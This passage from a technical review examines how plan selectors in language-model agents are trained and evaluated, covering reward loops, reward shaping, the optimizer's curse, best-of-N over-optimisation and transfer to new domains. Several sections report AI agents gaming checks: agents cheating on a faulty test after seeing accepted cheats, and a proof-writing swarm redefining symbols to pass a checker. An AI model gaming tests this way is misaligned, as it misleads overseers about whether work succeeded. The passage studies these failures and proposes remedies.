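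With a discount of 0.9 per plan, losing and replacing units forever earns a total reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Training the last missing unit of some other kind earns a reward of only 1 and may end the episode. A selector that maximised this reward would therefore avoid finishing the list if it had a way to lose units.

In every other case, the reward is exactly the reduction in the distance between the number of units and the target. When the number falls from k, which is at least the target T, to k′, which is below it, a designer could remove the loop by setting the reward to (k − T) − (T − k′), the surplus removed minus the shortfall created. With a target of 4, falling from 4 to 3 would then give a reward of −1.

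The loop is inferred from the code, and Tian and colleagues do not report that the agent exploited it. CoPiC completed all the StarCraft tasks. The available actions may also make the loop impossible, since the plans in the prompts contain only build and train commands, which don't destroy units. But Tian and colleagues hope to extend CoPiC to full games of StarCraft II, where units die constantly, so the same code would reward the agent for some of its losses.

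The reward also differs from the goal because it gives partial credit. One list asks for 16 workers, 3 Thors, 3 Banshees and 4 Ravens. If the agent starts with 12 workers, as in the prompt's example observation, completing the list earns a reward of 14. An agent that never learns to produce Ravens can still earn 10, but it fails the task. Partial credit makes learning easier, but the average reward can be high even when the success rate is zero.

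### Shaping without loops

Designers often add rewards for progress to help an agent learn, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to each move from s to s′:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

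Over two moves, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the discounted total is

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The middle state cancels out, as do all the intermediate states in a longer sequence of moves. Without a discount, a loop that returns to its starting state therefore adds exactly zero reward. In the StarCraft task, the potential could be minus the distance from the target. Falling from 4 units to 3 would then subtract 1 from the reward, and building the replacement would add it back.

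Klassen (2016), in slides about the paper, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 for each move and gains 100 at the goal. Suppose each move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, with no penalty for moving back. A move forward then gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so the two together gain 1, and circling forever earns more than reaching the goal. With potentials that rise by 3 at each step toward the goal, the move back loses an extra 3, and the loop loses 2, just as it did before shaping. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving toward its goal but not penalized for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

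The proof follows from the cancellation. Shaping changes the value of every action in state s by the same amount:

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

A selector compares candidate plans in the same state, so shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from each plan's value and leaves their ranking unchanged. This holds for any policy, so shaping preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

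Shaping is guaranteed only to preserve the preferences set by the original reward, so there has to be an original reward. If the StarCraft agent received only a discounted shaping reward and played forever, every policy would earn the same total of −Φ(s₀), and the selector would have nothing to learn. A designer should therefore reward completing the list and add the shaping reward to that. Shaping also can't introduce a preference that the original reward lacks, such as keeping a pet alive.

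Shaping may also speed up learning only a little. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose Q-values start from the potential. The benefit is therefore a head start, whose size depends on how good the potential is. The ideal potential is the value function, which the designer doesn't know. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping learned only marginally faster than ordinary shaping, but was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping rewards.

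### Rewards for success alone

NetHack's success-only reward is much harder to exploit than the StarCraft reward, because the agent can't earn reward by repeating partial progress. But early in training, it can leave the selector with nothing to learn from. If the agent succeeds in 5% of episodes, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 episodes before a rewrite of the programs earns a reward.

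The test for success can still be wrong. Tian and colleagues describe one task as finding a box or chest and attempting to open it, for instance with a key or by kicking it. If an attempt is enough to earn the reward, a reward of 1 does not mean that the box or chest is open.

A success-only reward also ignores side effects. In NetHack, kicking a box open can break the potions inside, but the reward is the same as for using a key. Reaching level 3 gives a reward of 1 even if the character is nearly dead or its pet has died. Discounting even rewards the selector for skipping precautions that take time, as long as the character usually survives until the end of the task. The designers could add a penalty for a dead pet or broken potions, but they would have to choose its size, and a bad choice would also misspecify the reward.

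### Why the top score is usually too high

Even with the right reward, picking the highest-scoring plan favours plans that the selector overrates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that if someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option is on average worse than estimated. As with the maximum in bootstrapping, this happens even if the estimates are unbiased (right on average), because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is positive.

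Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If all the plans have the same true value, the highest-scoring plan is overrated on average by 0.17 when there are 3 candidates and by 0.31 when there are 10.

This overrating is harmless by itself, since all the plans are equally good. It becomes harmful when the selector compares the top score with a threshold. An overrated plan can then pass when the selector should have rejected every plan.

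The further apart the plans' true values are, the more often the best plan wins and the less the winner is overrated. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options after an error in their simulation had understated the overrating. With the same noise of 0.2 and true values 0.2 apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the winner is overrated by 0.11 on average, more than twice the original figure. With true values 0.6 apart, the best option wins 98% of the time and the average overrating is about 0.01.

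A designer who checks the scores on randomly chosen plans can miss the problem, because the errors on those plans average out to zero. The check has to use plans that the selector chose. The curse largely disappears if the scores are calibrated, but calibration is a stricter requirement than unbiasedness.

Reinforcement learning corrects the scores of overrated plans faster than those of underrated ones, because the agent carries out overrated plans more often. Any errors that remain when training stops are no longer corrected.

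### Generators with noisier scores

The problem gets worse when the selector scores some generators' plans less accurately than others. Suppose generators A and B propose plans worth 0.6, while C's plans are worth 0.4. If the error in every score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the selector picks C's plan about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation for C rises to 0.4, it picks C's plan about 26% of the time, although C's plans are no better. The C plans it picks then have an average score of nearly 0.9, more than twice their true value.

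Adding accurately scored generators doesn't remove the selector's bias toward a noisily scored one. Suppose ten generators propose equally good plans, and the selector's scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 for one generator and 0.1 for the other nine. The selector then picks the noisily scored generator's plan 36% of the time instead of 10%. That generator could be the one with the most unusual style, or one added after the selector was trained.

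One remedy is to move each score toward the average value of plans, and to move noisy scores further. The 2026 blog post *The optimizer’s curse* notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from a year later both use this kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If true values have a mean m and standard deviation τ, and the score z has an error with standard deviation σ, the corrected score is

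$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(z - m)$$

Suppose m is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. A score of 0.9 with an error of 0.4 becomes 0.52, while a score of 0.65 with an error of 0.1 becomes 0.575. The selector now chooses the plan with the lower original score.

### More candidates and worse choices

Much of the evidence on mistaken scores comes from best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and a reward model, trained to predict their quality, picks one. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one reward model's scores as the true scores and trained other reward models on its preferences. They observed what they called over-optimisation, where the chosen answers' learned scores kept rising as N grew but their true scores eventually fell.

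An invented example illustrates the mechanism. Let u be a plan's score as a percentile, so that u = 0.9 means it scores above 90% of plans. Suppose its true value is u − ½u²⁰. The score is then a good guide for most plans, but it badly overrates those at the very top. The plan that wins among n candidates has an average true value of

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\left(u - \tfrac{1}{2}u^{20}\right) du = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{2(n+20)}$$

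| Candidates | Average percentile of chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.68 |
| 8 | 89% | 0.75 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.62 |
| 500 | 99.8% | 0.52 |

The best number of candidates is 8. With 500, the selector nearly always finds one of the overrated plans, although its choice is still slightly better than a random plan.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, produced a similar curve by deliberately corrupting a reward model. They had a language model write 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality among the highest-scoring ones. If this affects the top 5% of responses, the chance of drawing at least one of them rises from 14% with 3 candidates to 92% with 50. With roughly 50 or more candidates, choosing less greedily improved the true reward by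 about 10%.

Khalaf and colleagues also repeated the set-up of Gao and colleagues, using small reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, a quarter of them mislabeled in some runs. The true reward rose and then fell in some cases, but not all. Khalaf and colleagues describe this kind of reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem does not establish this. It shows that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, so the true reward could also keep rising, keep falling, or fall before it rises.

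Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, it is

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here ε is the typical error of the reward model on the generator's answers, and C grows as the ideal policy relies more on answers that the generator rarely writes. The first term shrinks with N because more attempts make a good answer more likely. The second grows because more attempts also include more answers that the reward model scores wrongly. They prove that the loss does grow this way in some problems.

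A reward model with a small average error can still be very wrong on a few answers. If ε is 0.05, the mean squared error is 0.0025, and the model could be wrong by 1 on 0.25% of answers and exactly right on the rest. A set of three candidates has a 0.7% chance of including such an error, but a set of 100 has a 22% chance.

In tests with several language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, as predicted. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K for ordinary best-of-N.

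CoPiC chooses among only three plans, so it is probably far from the point where adding candidates does harm. Its plans also come from three different programs, while these experiments draw repeated samples from one model. The results are a bigger concern for systems that choose among dozens of attempts, or that keep changing the generators to raise the selector's scores.

### Programs rewritten from chosen plans

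CoPiC's generators are planning programs, and the language model that rewrites them reads a record of the plans the selector chose. If the selector scores a certain kind of plan too highly, the record contains too many examples of it, and the new programs may propose it more often.

Suppose a third of the plans use a flawed shortcut, and the selector is twice as likely to choose a plan with the shortcut as one without it. Half the plans in the record then use it. If the new programs copy these proportions, the share rises to two thirds in the next record, then 80%, then 89%. The selector's preference stays the same, but its effect compounds with each rewrite.

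Outcomes normally break this loop. The record marks each episode as a success or failure, and the selector also trains on the reward. A shortcut that causes failures should therefore do worse in both the record and the selector's training, unless the test for success is wrong too. The StarCraft task is somewhat better protected because the selector and the language model learn from different information. The selector trains on the reward, while the rewriting prompt refers to the number of units produced and includes an instruction to make programs faster. If the selector learned to exploit the loop of lost and replaced units, the language model would still be instructed to complete the list quickly.

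In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told the agents to report any problem they couldn't solve. With the main model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier programs, which were labelled accepted if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents who could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who could see only honest work.

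Cheats spread even when they were labelled as rejected. An AI reviewer that read the programs approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that the record gives agents both a working method and a sign of approval. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

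Something similar happened in a swarm of Google DeepMind agents writing mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026). One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the checker accepted the result. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

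These cases are only an analogy for CoPiC. Its language model improves programs and is not working under a rule that forbids the easiest solution, and Vaid's agents faced tests that no honest program could pass. But CoPiC's record has the same basic weakness, because the system models its next programs on whatever it has accepted. The record leaves out rejected plans, though, which may keep some bad ideas from spreading. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from a shared record has this effect.

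### Remedies and their costs

#### Outcome checks

The most direct remedy is to check what the agent achieved with a test that is not used in training. In the StarCraft task, designers could count completed lists separately and check whether reward rises while completions do not. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In CoPiC, this would mean checking episodes before the language model reads them.

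Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labeled accepted in the record. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell only from 96% to 68%.

Checking first delays each rewrite, and someone has to write the check. A short script can detect whether a vase is in a safe, but judging whether a software patch is correct is much harder. If designers start training on the hidden check, it becomes another reward that the agent can exploit, and they need a new hidden check.

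#### Pessimistic scores

Pessimism means giving less credit to high scores that may be errors. Huang and colleagues do this by choosing among all the high-scoring answers instead of always taking the top one. An answer with score z gets a weight proportional to z − λ if z is above a cutoff λ, and zero otherwise. A parameter β sets the cutoff through the condition

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(z_i - \lambda,\, 0)}{\beta} = 1$$

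For three plans with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of 0.65 and shares of 83%, 17% and 0%. With β = 0.5, the shares are 44%, 31% and 24%, and with β = 0.05 the top plan gets everything. The full algorithm uses one set of answers to find the cutoff and draws its choice from a second set.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as N grows, and in their GSM8K tests accuracy didn't fall. But reaching the best possible guarantee takes more computation. The number of answers needed is proportional to 1/ε, compared with ε^(−2/3) for the weaker guarantee that best-of-N can reach. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 100 answers instead of about 22. The ideal β also depends on the reward model's error, which the designer may not know.

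Too much pessimism makes the selector reject good plans just because they are unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises an earlier approach for this and proposes a pessimistic score whose accuracy on GSM8K keeps improving as the number of candidates N grows. But when an agent needs an original solution, any penalty on unfamiliar plans makes the selector less likely to choose one.

#### Fewer candidates or softer choices

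Reducing the number of candidates gives the selector fewer chances to choose an overrated plan but lowers coverage. In the earlier example of three independent generators, removing one cuts coverage from 94% to 84%, and selection accuracy would have to rise from 80% to 89% to keep the same success rate. Reducing the number of candidates therefore makes more sense for a system with 50 attempts than for CoPiC.

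A designer can also keep all the candidates and choose among them at random, giving those with higher scores a greater chance. Khalaf and colleagues study a rule that gives an answer with score z a probability proportional to e^(λz), where λ is now the inverse of the temperature. CoPiC samples by the same rule during training, with λ = 1.

The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best λ or the best number of candidates, using a sample of answers that have both a learned score and a true reward. Collecting true rewards is often the expensive part, but the designer has to do it only once for a fixed generator and reward model. After CoPiC rewrites its programs, the old setting may no longer be the best.

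#### Limits on drift from the starting model

Designers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This prevents a small error in the reward from changing the model's whole behaviour. PPO's clipping limits each update but not the total change over many updates, so it doesn't replace this penalty.

A KL penalty can be too weak against rare, extreme errors in the reward model. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of bad answer one time in a million, and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.08. If the reward model overrates these answers by 1,000, the average score rises by about 10, so the penalty hardly matters unless its weight is very large. Khalaf and colleagues cite a proof that reward hacking can survive a KL penalty when errors are this extreme.

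Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence instead, which is half the average squared change in relative probability:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Here π_ref is the starting model and π is the new one. In the same example, where the bad answer becomes 10,000 times as likely, the divergence is about 50 instead of 0.08. The selection rule with the cutoff λ comes from this penalty.

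Limiting how far the selector can drift from its starting model also preserves that model's mistakes. CoPiC's selector starts out preferring plausible text, so a strong limit would keep it choosing the safe plan when the agent is holding nothing. A limit makes more sense late in training, when the reference can be a selector that already succeeds.

#### Audits by generator

An audit by generator compares the scores of chosen plans with their results, separately for each generator. It would easily show that generator C in the earlier example is overrated, since its chosen plans have an average score near 0.9 but succeed 40% of the time. Twenty of these plans would be enough, because the standard error of the success rate would be about 11 percentage points and the gap is about 50. Detecting an overrating of 10 points takes about 100 chosen plans, which may take a long time to collect if the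 generator is rarely chosen.

For such an audit, CoPiC would first have to record which program proposed each chosen plan. Each rewrite also produces new programs, and 20 episodes may not contain enough choices to audit all three before the next rewrite. The designers could rewrite the programs less often, or combine results from several versions, though some of the data would then describe programs no longer in use.

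## Using a selector on new tasks, generators and domains

After training, a selector may be used on a new task, with a new generator or in a new domain. For example, a selector trained to choose plans for putting vases in safes might have to choose among plans for putting candles in drawers, plans written by a different language model, or plans for a dungeon game instead of a household simulator. A selector can work well after one of these changes and fail after another. The evidence that selectors transfer is fairly good for new tasks and for some new generators, but much weaker for new domains.

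### New tasks in a known environment

After training on 20 ALFWorld tasks of each type, CoPiC failed only one of 134 test tasks. Each test task is a combination of object, receptacle (a container or surface) and room that does not occur in the training set. Both sets have the same six task types, commands, observation format and reward, so the result shows generalisation within a domain.

Tian and colleagues call this ability "zero-shot adaptation", meaning that CoPiC needs no further training or queries to a large model on the test tasks. They call the selector "domain-adaptive" in the sense that it adapts to a domain by training there. They trained CoPiC separately for ALFWorld, NetHack and StarCraft II, and did not test a selector trained in one on the others.

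The programs also partly explain the ALFWorld result. Each program takes the object type and the receptacle type as inputs, so a program that can put a vase in a safe can try to put a candle in a drawer without any changes. Programs can generalise well even without a selector. In *Write Once, Plan Many*, reusable programs solved an average of 99.3% of problems across 15 visual planning domains, with 20 problems in each. Having GPT-6-Astra write new code for every problem solved 90.7% and cost almost nine times as much.

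Researchers could separate the two contributions with ALFWorld, which has 134 unseen tasks and another 140 test tasks whose combinations occur in training. They could freeze the programs and compare the trained selector with random choice on both sets. If the selector's lead were about the same on both, that would suggest its own skill carries over to new combinations.

Similar evidence comes from programming. Kang, Chen and Yen (2026), in *Self-Guided Planning and Repair Framework for Code Generation (Student Abstract)*, trained a selector on only the HumanEval benchmark to choose a planning strategy for each problem. Their system scored 4.9 points higher than an existing prompting method on HumanEval and 5.5 points higher on MBPP, which was not used in training. Both benchmarks ask for short Python programs, so MBPP tests transfer to new tasks more than to a new domain. The system also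 repairs incorrect programs over several rounds, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

### Stronger generators from the same family

CoPiC's frozen selector worked with newly written programs, and a scoring model trained on Phi-3-mini's actions helped three other agents. In a more controlled test, Toshniwal and colleagues used their selectors, trained only on answers from Qwen3-1.7B, to choose among eight answers from Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B.

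The table averages results over the three mathematics contests, which have 30 problems each. "Gap closed" is the share of the difference between a single answer and a perfect choice that the selector recovers. The selector trained on mathematics chose the mathematics answers, and the one trained on code chose the programs.

| Generator | Maths, single answer | Maths, selector | Maths, gap closed | Code, single answer | Code, selector | Code, gap closed |
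|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 51.8% | 63% | 33.5% | 36.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.5% | 69.9% | 63% | 52.0% | 52.7% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 73.5% | 73% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 7% |

On mathematics, the selector worked at least as well with the stronger generators. On the HMMT 2025 problems, it reached 56.3% with answers from Qwen3-8B, where perfect selection would have reached 56.7%.

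On code, most of the benefit disappeared. The selector gained only 0.7 points with either of the larger generators, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Better selection was still possible, since an untrained 8-billion-parameter selector closed 29% of the gap for Qwen3-4B and 22% for Qwen3-8B. The small selector may have gained little because stronger models make subtler programming mistakes than it encountered in training. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that their method teaches a transferable notion of solution quality, but the results support this much better for mathematics than for code.

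All three generators belong to the Qwen3 family and probably write in similar ways. A model from another developer might format its answers differently or make other kinds of mistakes.

### Generators from other developers

*Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests a system called CR-Planner with generators from three developers. CR-Planner solves a problem in many small steps. At each step, one small critic chooses whether to reason, write a search query or retrieve a document. The generator or a search tool then supplies several options, and another critic picks one. Li and colleagues trained these critics, which have 8 billion parameters, on tree searches that used GPT-4 as the generator.

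CR-Planner was then tested with other generators, using the same critics, on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. GPT-4 solved 31 problems alone and 54 with CR-Planner. Claude 3.5 went from 28 to 42, and Llama 3.1 from 23 to 31. The critics seem to help all three generators, but they helped GPT-4 most.

Li and colleagues suggest that the critics are better suited to GPT-4 because they were trained on its data. The other two models may also have proposed fewer good options, in which case even a perfect critic would have helped them less. Comparing each result with the result of a perfect choice, as in the table above, could distinguish these explanations. CR-Planner also gives the generators access to textbooks and solved problems, so not all of the gain comes from selection.

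### Selecting by shared evidence

*TRACE* includes a broader test, with six versions of a search agent. For each question, an agent makes 16 separate attempts, and the selector chooses one. The TRACE selector uses the agent's queries and the passages it found, as well as the final answers.

The method represents all 16 attempts as one graph. Each query is a node, linked to nodes for the passages it returned. If two attempts found the same passage, the graph has a node for each occurrence and a link between them. The separate nodes preserve which query led to each passage. In longer searches, where agents open web pages, different attempts often read different parts of the same page, so the graph has a node for each document, linked to every passage from it.

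A frozen language model turns each text into a list of numbers. A small neural network then passes information along the links four times, so the node for a passage can reflect the queries that led other attempts to the same source. The network scores each attempt using the attempt's answer, the nodes from that attempt alone, and the number of attempts that gave the same answer. It returns the answer with the highest score without writing any new text.

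Training is supervised. The designers know which of the stored answers are right, and they minimise the sum of three losses. One loss trains the network to classify each answer as right or wrong. Another compares all the scores s for a question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \text{ right}} e^{s_i}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The fraction is the chance of drawing a right answer from a softmax over the scores. For example, if one right answer scores 1 and two wrong answers score 2 and 0, the chance is 24% and the loss is 1.41. The remaining loss widens the gap between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one.

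The designers trained one selector for questions that need only short searches, using attempts by Qwen2.5-14B on two question sets. They tested it on seven question sets with attempts from two sizes of Qwen2.5, each in three versions: the base model, one fine-tuned on successful searches, and one trained by reinforcement learning (RL). "Overlap" is the average similarity between the sets of passages that two attempts found, where 1 means the sets are identical. The fusion column shows results when the larger model Qwen3-32B reads all the attempts' final solutions and writes a new answer.

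| Agent | One attempt | Majority vote | TRACE | Fusion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 24.6% | 38.1% | 41.2% | 42.4% | 0.36 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 36.6% | 46.0% | 48.3% | 48.1% | 0.56 |
| 7B, RL | 44.0% | 45.1% | 45.8% | 46.5% | 0.87 |
| 14B, base | 29.5% | 42.6% | 45.2% | 43.9% | 0.50 |
| 14B, fine-tuned | 38.8% | 47.2% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 0.60 |
| 14B, RL | 46.9% | 47.6% | 47.9% | 48.5% | 0.83 |

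The selector beat voting with every agent, but its lead fell to 0.7 and 0.3 points with the two agents trained by RL. These agents tend to find the same passages on every attempt, which leaves less independent evidence to compare. As a result, the best agent for a single attempt is not always the best one to use with a selector. The 7B agent trained by RL scores 7 points higher than the fine-tuned 7B agent on one attempt, but 2.5 points lower with 16 attempts and TRACE.

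Fusion did better than TRACE for three of the six agents, but it took 12 times as much computing time on the one set of attempts where the designers measured both.

For long searches, the designers trained a separate selector and tested it on three benchmarks with two agents, OpenResearcher-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120B. Its average accuracy was 78.6%, 3.1 points above majority voting and 1.9 points above voting weighted by the agents' confidence. A single attempt averaged 59.7%, and a perfect selector would have reached 90.9%. The lead over majority voting was 2.6 points for the OpenResearcher agent and 3.5 for gpt-oss-120B. The selector's training data also comes from the OpenResearcher project, so the OpenResearcher agent may not be entirely new to it.

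When the designers stopped information from passing between attempts, accuracy on long searches fell to 72.7%, below the accuracy of majority voting. Shared evidence may also help the selector work with new agents, because two attempts can use the same web page even if their agents write very differently. But the designers trained separate selectors for short and long searches, so these results don't show that either selector would work on searches of the other length.

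### Between mathematics and code

Toshniwal and colleagues also tested each of their selectors in the other's domain. On AIME 2025, with answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the selector trained on code reached 44.6%, compared with 54.2% for the one trained on mathematics and 38.3% without training. On LiveCodeBench, the selector trained on mathematics reached 36.5%, compared with 36.8% for the one trained on code and 34.7% without training.

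Training on mathematics therefore improved results on code about four fifths as much as training on code did. Training on code provided about a third of the possible improvement on mathematics, averaged over the three mathematics contests. The selector trained on code also did worse than majority voting in eight of the nine combinations of contest and generator.

Some of what transfers may be the ability to compare answers and choose one, which both kinds of training teach. The noisier labels for code may explain why training on code teaches less about spotting mistakes.

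### From terminals to software and science

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier called Scout to find mistakes in agents' work. Their data consisted of 1,851 attempts at command-line tasks and 565 attempts at software issues, with each step labelled correct or incorrect. They trained Scout first on written explanations of these labels and then with reinforcement learning.

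About 91% of the steps are correct, so Scout could get most labels right by approving everything. The reward for a failed attempt therefore includes the share of correct steps that Scout approves multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it catches. This product is zero if Scout approves every step.

Rahman and colleagues then used Scout to choose among finished attempts, scoring each by the probability that Scout would judge it correct.

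| Benchmark | Training attempts in this domain | Attempts per task | One attempt | Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 1,851 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 565 | about 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 0 | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Rahman and colleagues link Scout's larger gain on Terminal-Bench to the larger share of training data from that domain. This is plausible, but Scout also had more attempts to choose from there than on SWE-bench. The number of attempts also makes BixBench hard to compare. Scout gained 3.1 points there, more than on SWE-bench, despite having no training in biology, but choosing from 16 attempts probably left much more room for improvement. On SWE-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best single agent in the comparison, solved 76.8% of issues with a single attempt, and Scout beat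 it by only 1.2 points.

Even so, the BixBench result is an encouraging sign of transfer to a new domain. Scout also chose better than two much larger general models on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% and 75.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 80.9% and 77.4%.

### Specialised critics and general judges

To compare specialised critics with a general model, Li and colleagues replaced CR-Planner's fine-tuned critics with GPT-4 on the olympiad problems and on StackBio, a set of biology questions that require the system to find relevant documents. GPT-4 improved on the baseline in both domains, but the fine-tuned critics did better. Their advantage was larger on StackBio, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater need for domain knowledge in that set.

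CoPiC's trained selector also outperformed GPT-4.1 used as a judge. These results are good evidence for training a selector in the domain where it will be used. They don't show how a critic trained on programming would do in biology, because Li and colleagues trained separate critics for each domain. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are old models, and a current model might be a much better judge.

### Failures outside the training domain

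A selector can lose nearly all its skill when the domain changes. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests models that judge translations of ordinary language into formal logic. It measures the chance that a model scores a correct translation above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One reward model, trained on whether the whole translation was correct, scored 0.76 in its own domain but only 0.51 to 0.58 on six other styles of logic problem.

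Suppose a selector chooses among three candidates, one of which is right, and the scores of right and wrong candidates follow normal distributions with equal spread. A selector that ranks pairs correctly 76% of the time would pick the right candidate about 64% of the time. If it ranked only 54% of pairs correctly, the average for the six other styles, it would pick the right candidate about 37% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice.

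Other designs generalized better. The best version tested of a model that generates its verdict as text scored 0.96 in its own domain and between 0.64 and 0.96 on the new styles. A reward model that scores each step did better on three of the new styles than in its own domain and worse on the other three. Most of these test sets contain artificial errors, so results on real mistakes might differ.

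The best type of selector can also depend on the domain. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares four types of reward model. On questions covering many subjects, a model that gave the whole solution one score did about as well as one that scored every step. A model that wrote out a judgement of each step did worse than the others. The results for mathematics alone were different. In medicine and law, however, the models that wrote out their judgements had a strong advantage. The type that works best on mathematics may therefore be the wrong choice for another subject.

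### Why a change of domain causes errors

#### Different words for actions

Because CoPiC scores plans by the likelihood of their text, training in ALFWorld may raise the probability of phrases such as "open drawer 1". NetHack has skills called "loot" and "apply", and StarCraft plans contain commands such as "BUILD REFINERY". Training in ALFWorld doesn't teach a selector which of these earn reward, so its scores for them mostly reflect the probabilities assigned by the original language model. The length correction can also distort scores. If "melee_attack" counts as one word but consists of several tokens, it may score lower than an equally sensible skill with a shorter name.

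*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why reward models based on the probability of a text generalise less well than models with a separate output for the score. It proves that a model of the first type can learn to recognise right answers without learning to write them, which rules out one suggested explanation. CoPiC uses a different formula but also relies on text probabilities, so designers should test it on reworded commands. If changing "take vase 1" to "pick up vase 1" reverses the ranking of two plans, the selector is unlikely to work in an environment with entirely new commands.

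#### Different rewards

The same behaviour can earn different rewards in different domains. In StarCraft, plans that produce needed units soon earn more reward, whereas in NetHack the best plan may be to eat or retreat. A selector that learned in StarCraft to prefer immediate progress could therefore let a NetHack character starve.

Retraining the selector is the natural remedy, but it requires a reliable source of reward in the new domain. Toshniwal and colleagues labelled their mathematics answers with a checker based on Math-Verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests Math-Verify on 168 answers that are hard to compare with the reference answer. Math-Verify agreed with the true label for only 10 of them, while the language model GPT-OSS-120B agreed for 160. If a selector were trained on such answers with Math-Verify's labels, most of its rewards would be wrong.

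#### Different typical errors

A mistake can be a stronger sign of failure in one domain than in another. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents solved the task in 72% of attempts that contained a mistake, because failing tests and error messages helped them correct it. Agents on command-line tasks recovered only 19% of the time. A selector trained on command-line tasks could learn that an early mistake usually means failure, and so reject many software attempts that recovered.

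#### Scores on different scales

A threshold chosen in one domain may be wrong in another. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 92% of failed command-line attempts but only 32% of failed software attempts. A system that keeps working until such a judge accepts a plan will accept many more bad plans on software tasks. Designers need to choose thresholds again after a change of domain or generator, including the score at which the selector chooses "none of these".

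### A test before deployment

Designers can check for these problems by leaving something out of training and testing the selector on it. They should hold out a generator, a task type and a domain separately, because a single test that changes all of them won't show which change caused a failure. For CoPiC, the tests could look like this:

| Held out | Train the selector on | Test it on |
|---|---|---|
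| Generator | ALFWorld programs by GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | ALFWorld programs by Qwen2.5-Coder |
| Task type | Five ALFWorld task types | Cooling an object and placing it |
| Domain | ALFWorld and NetHack | StarCraft II |

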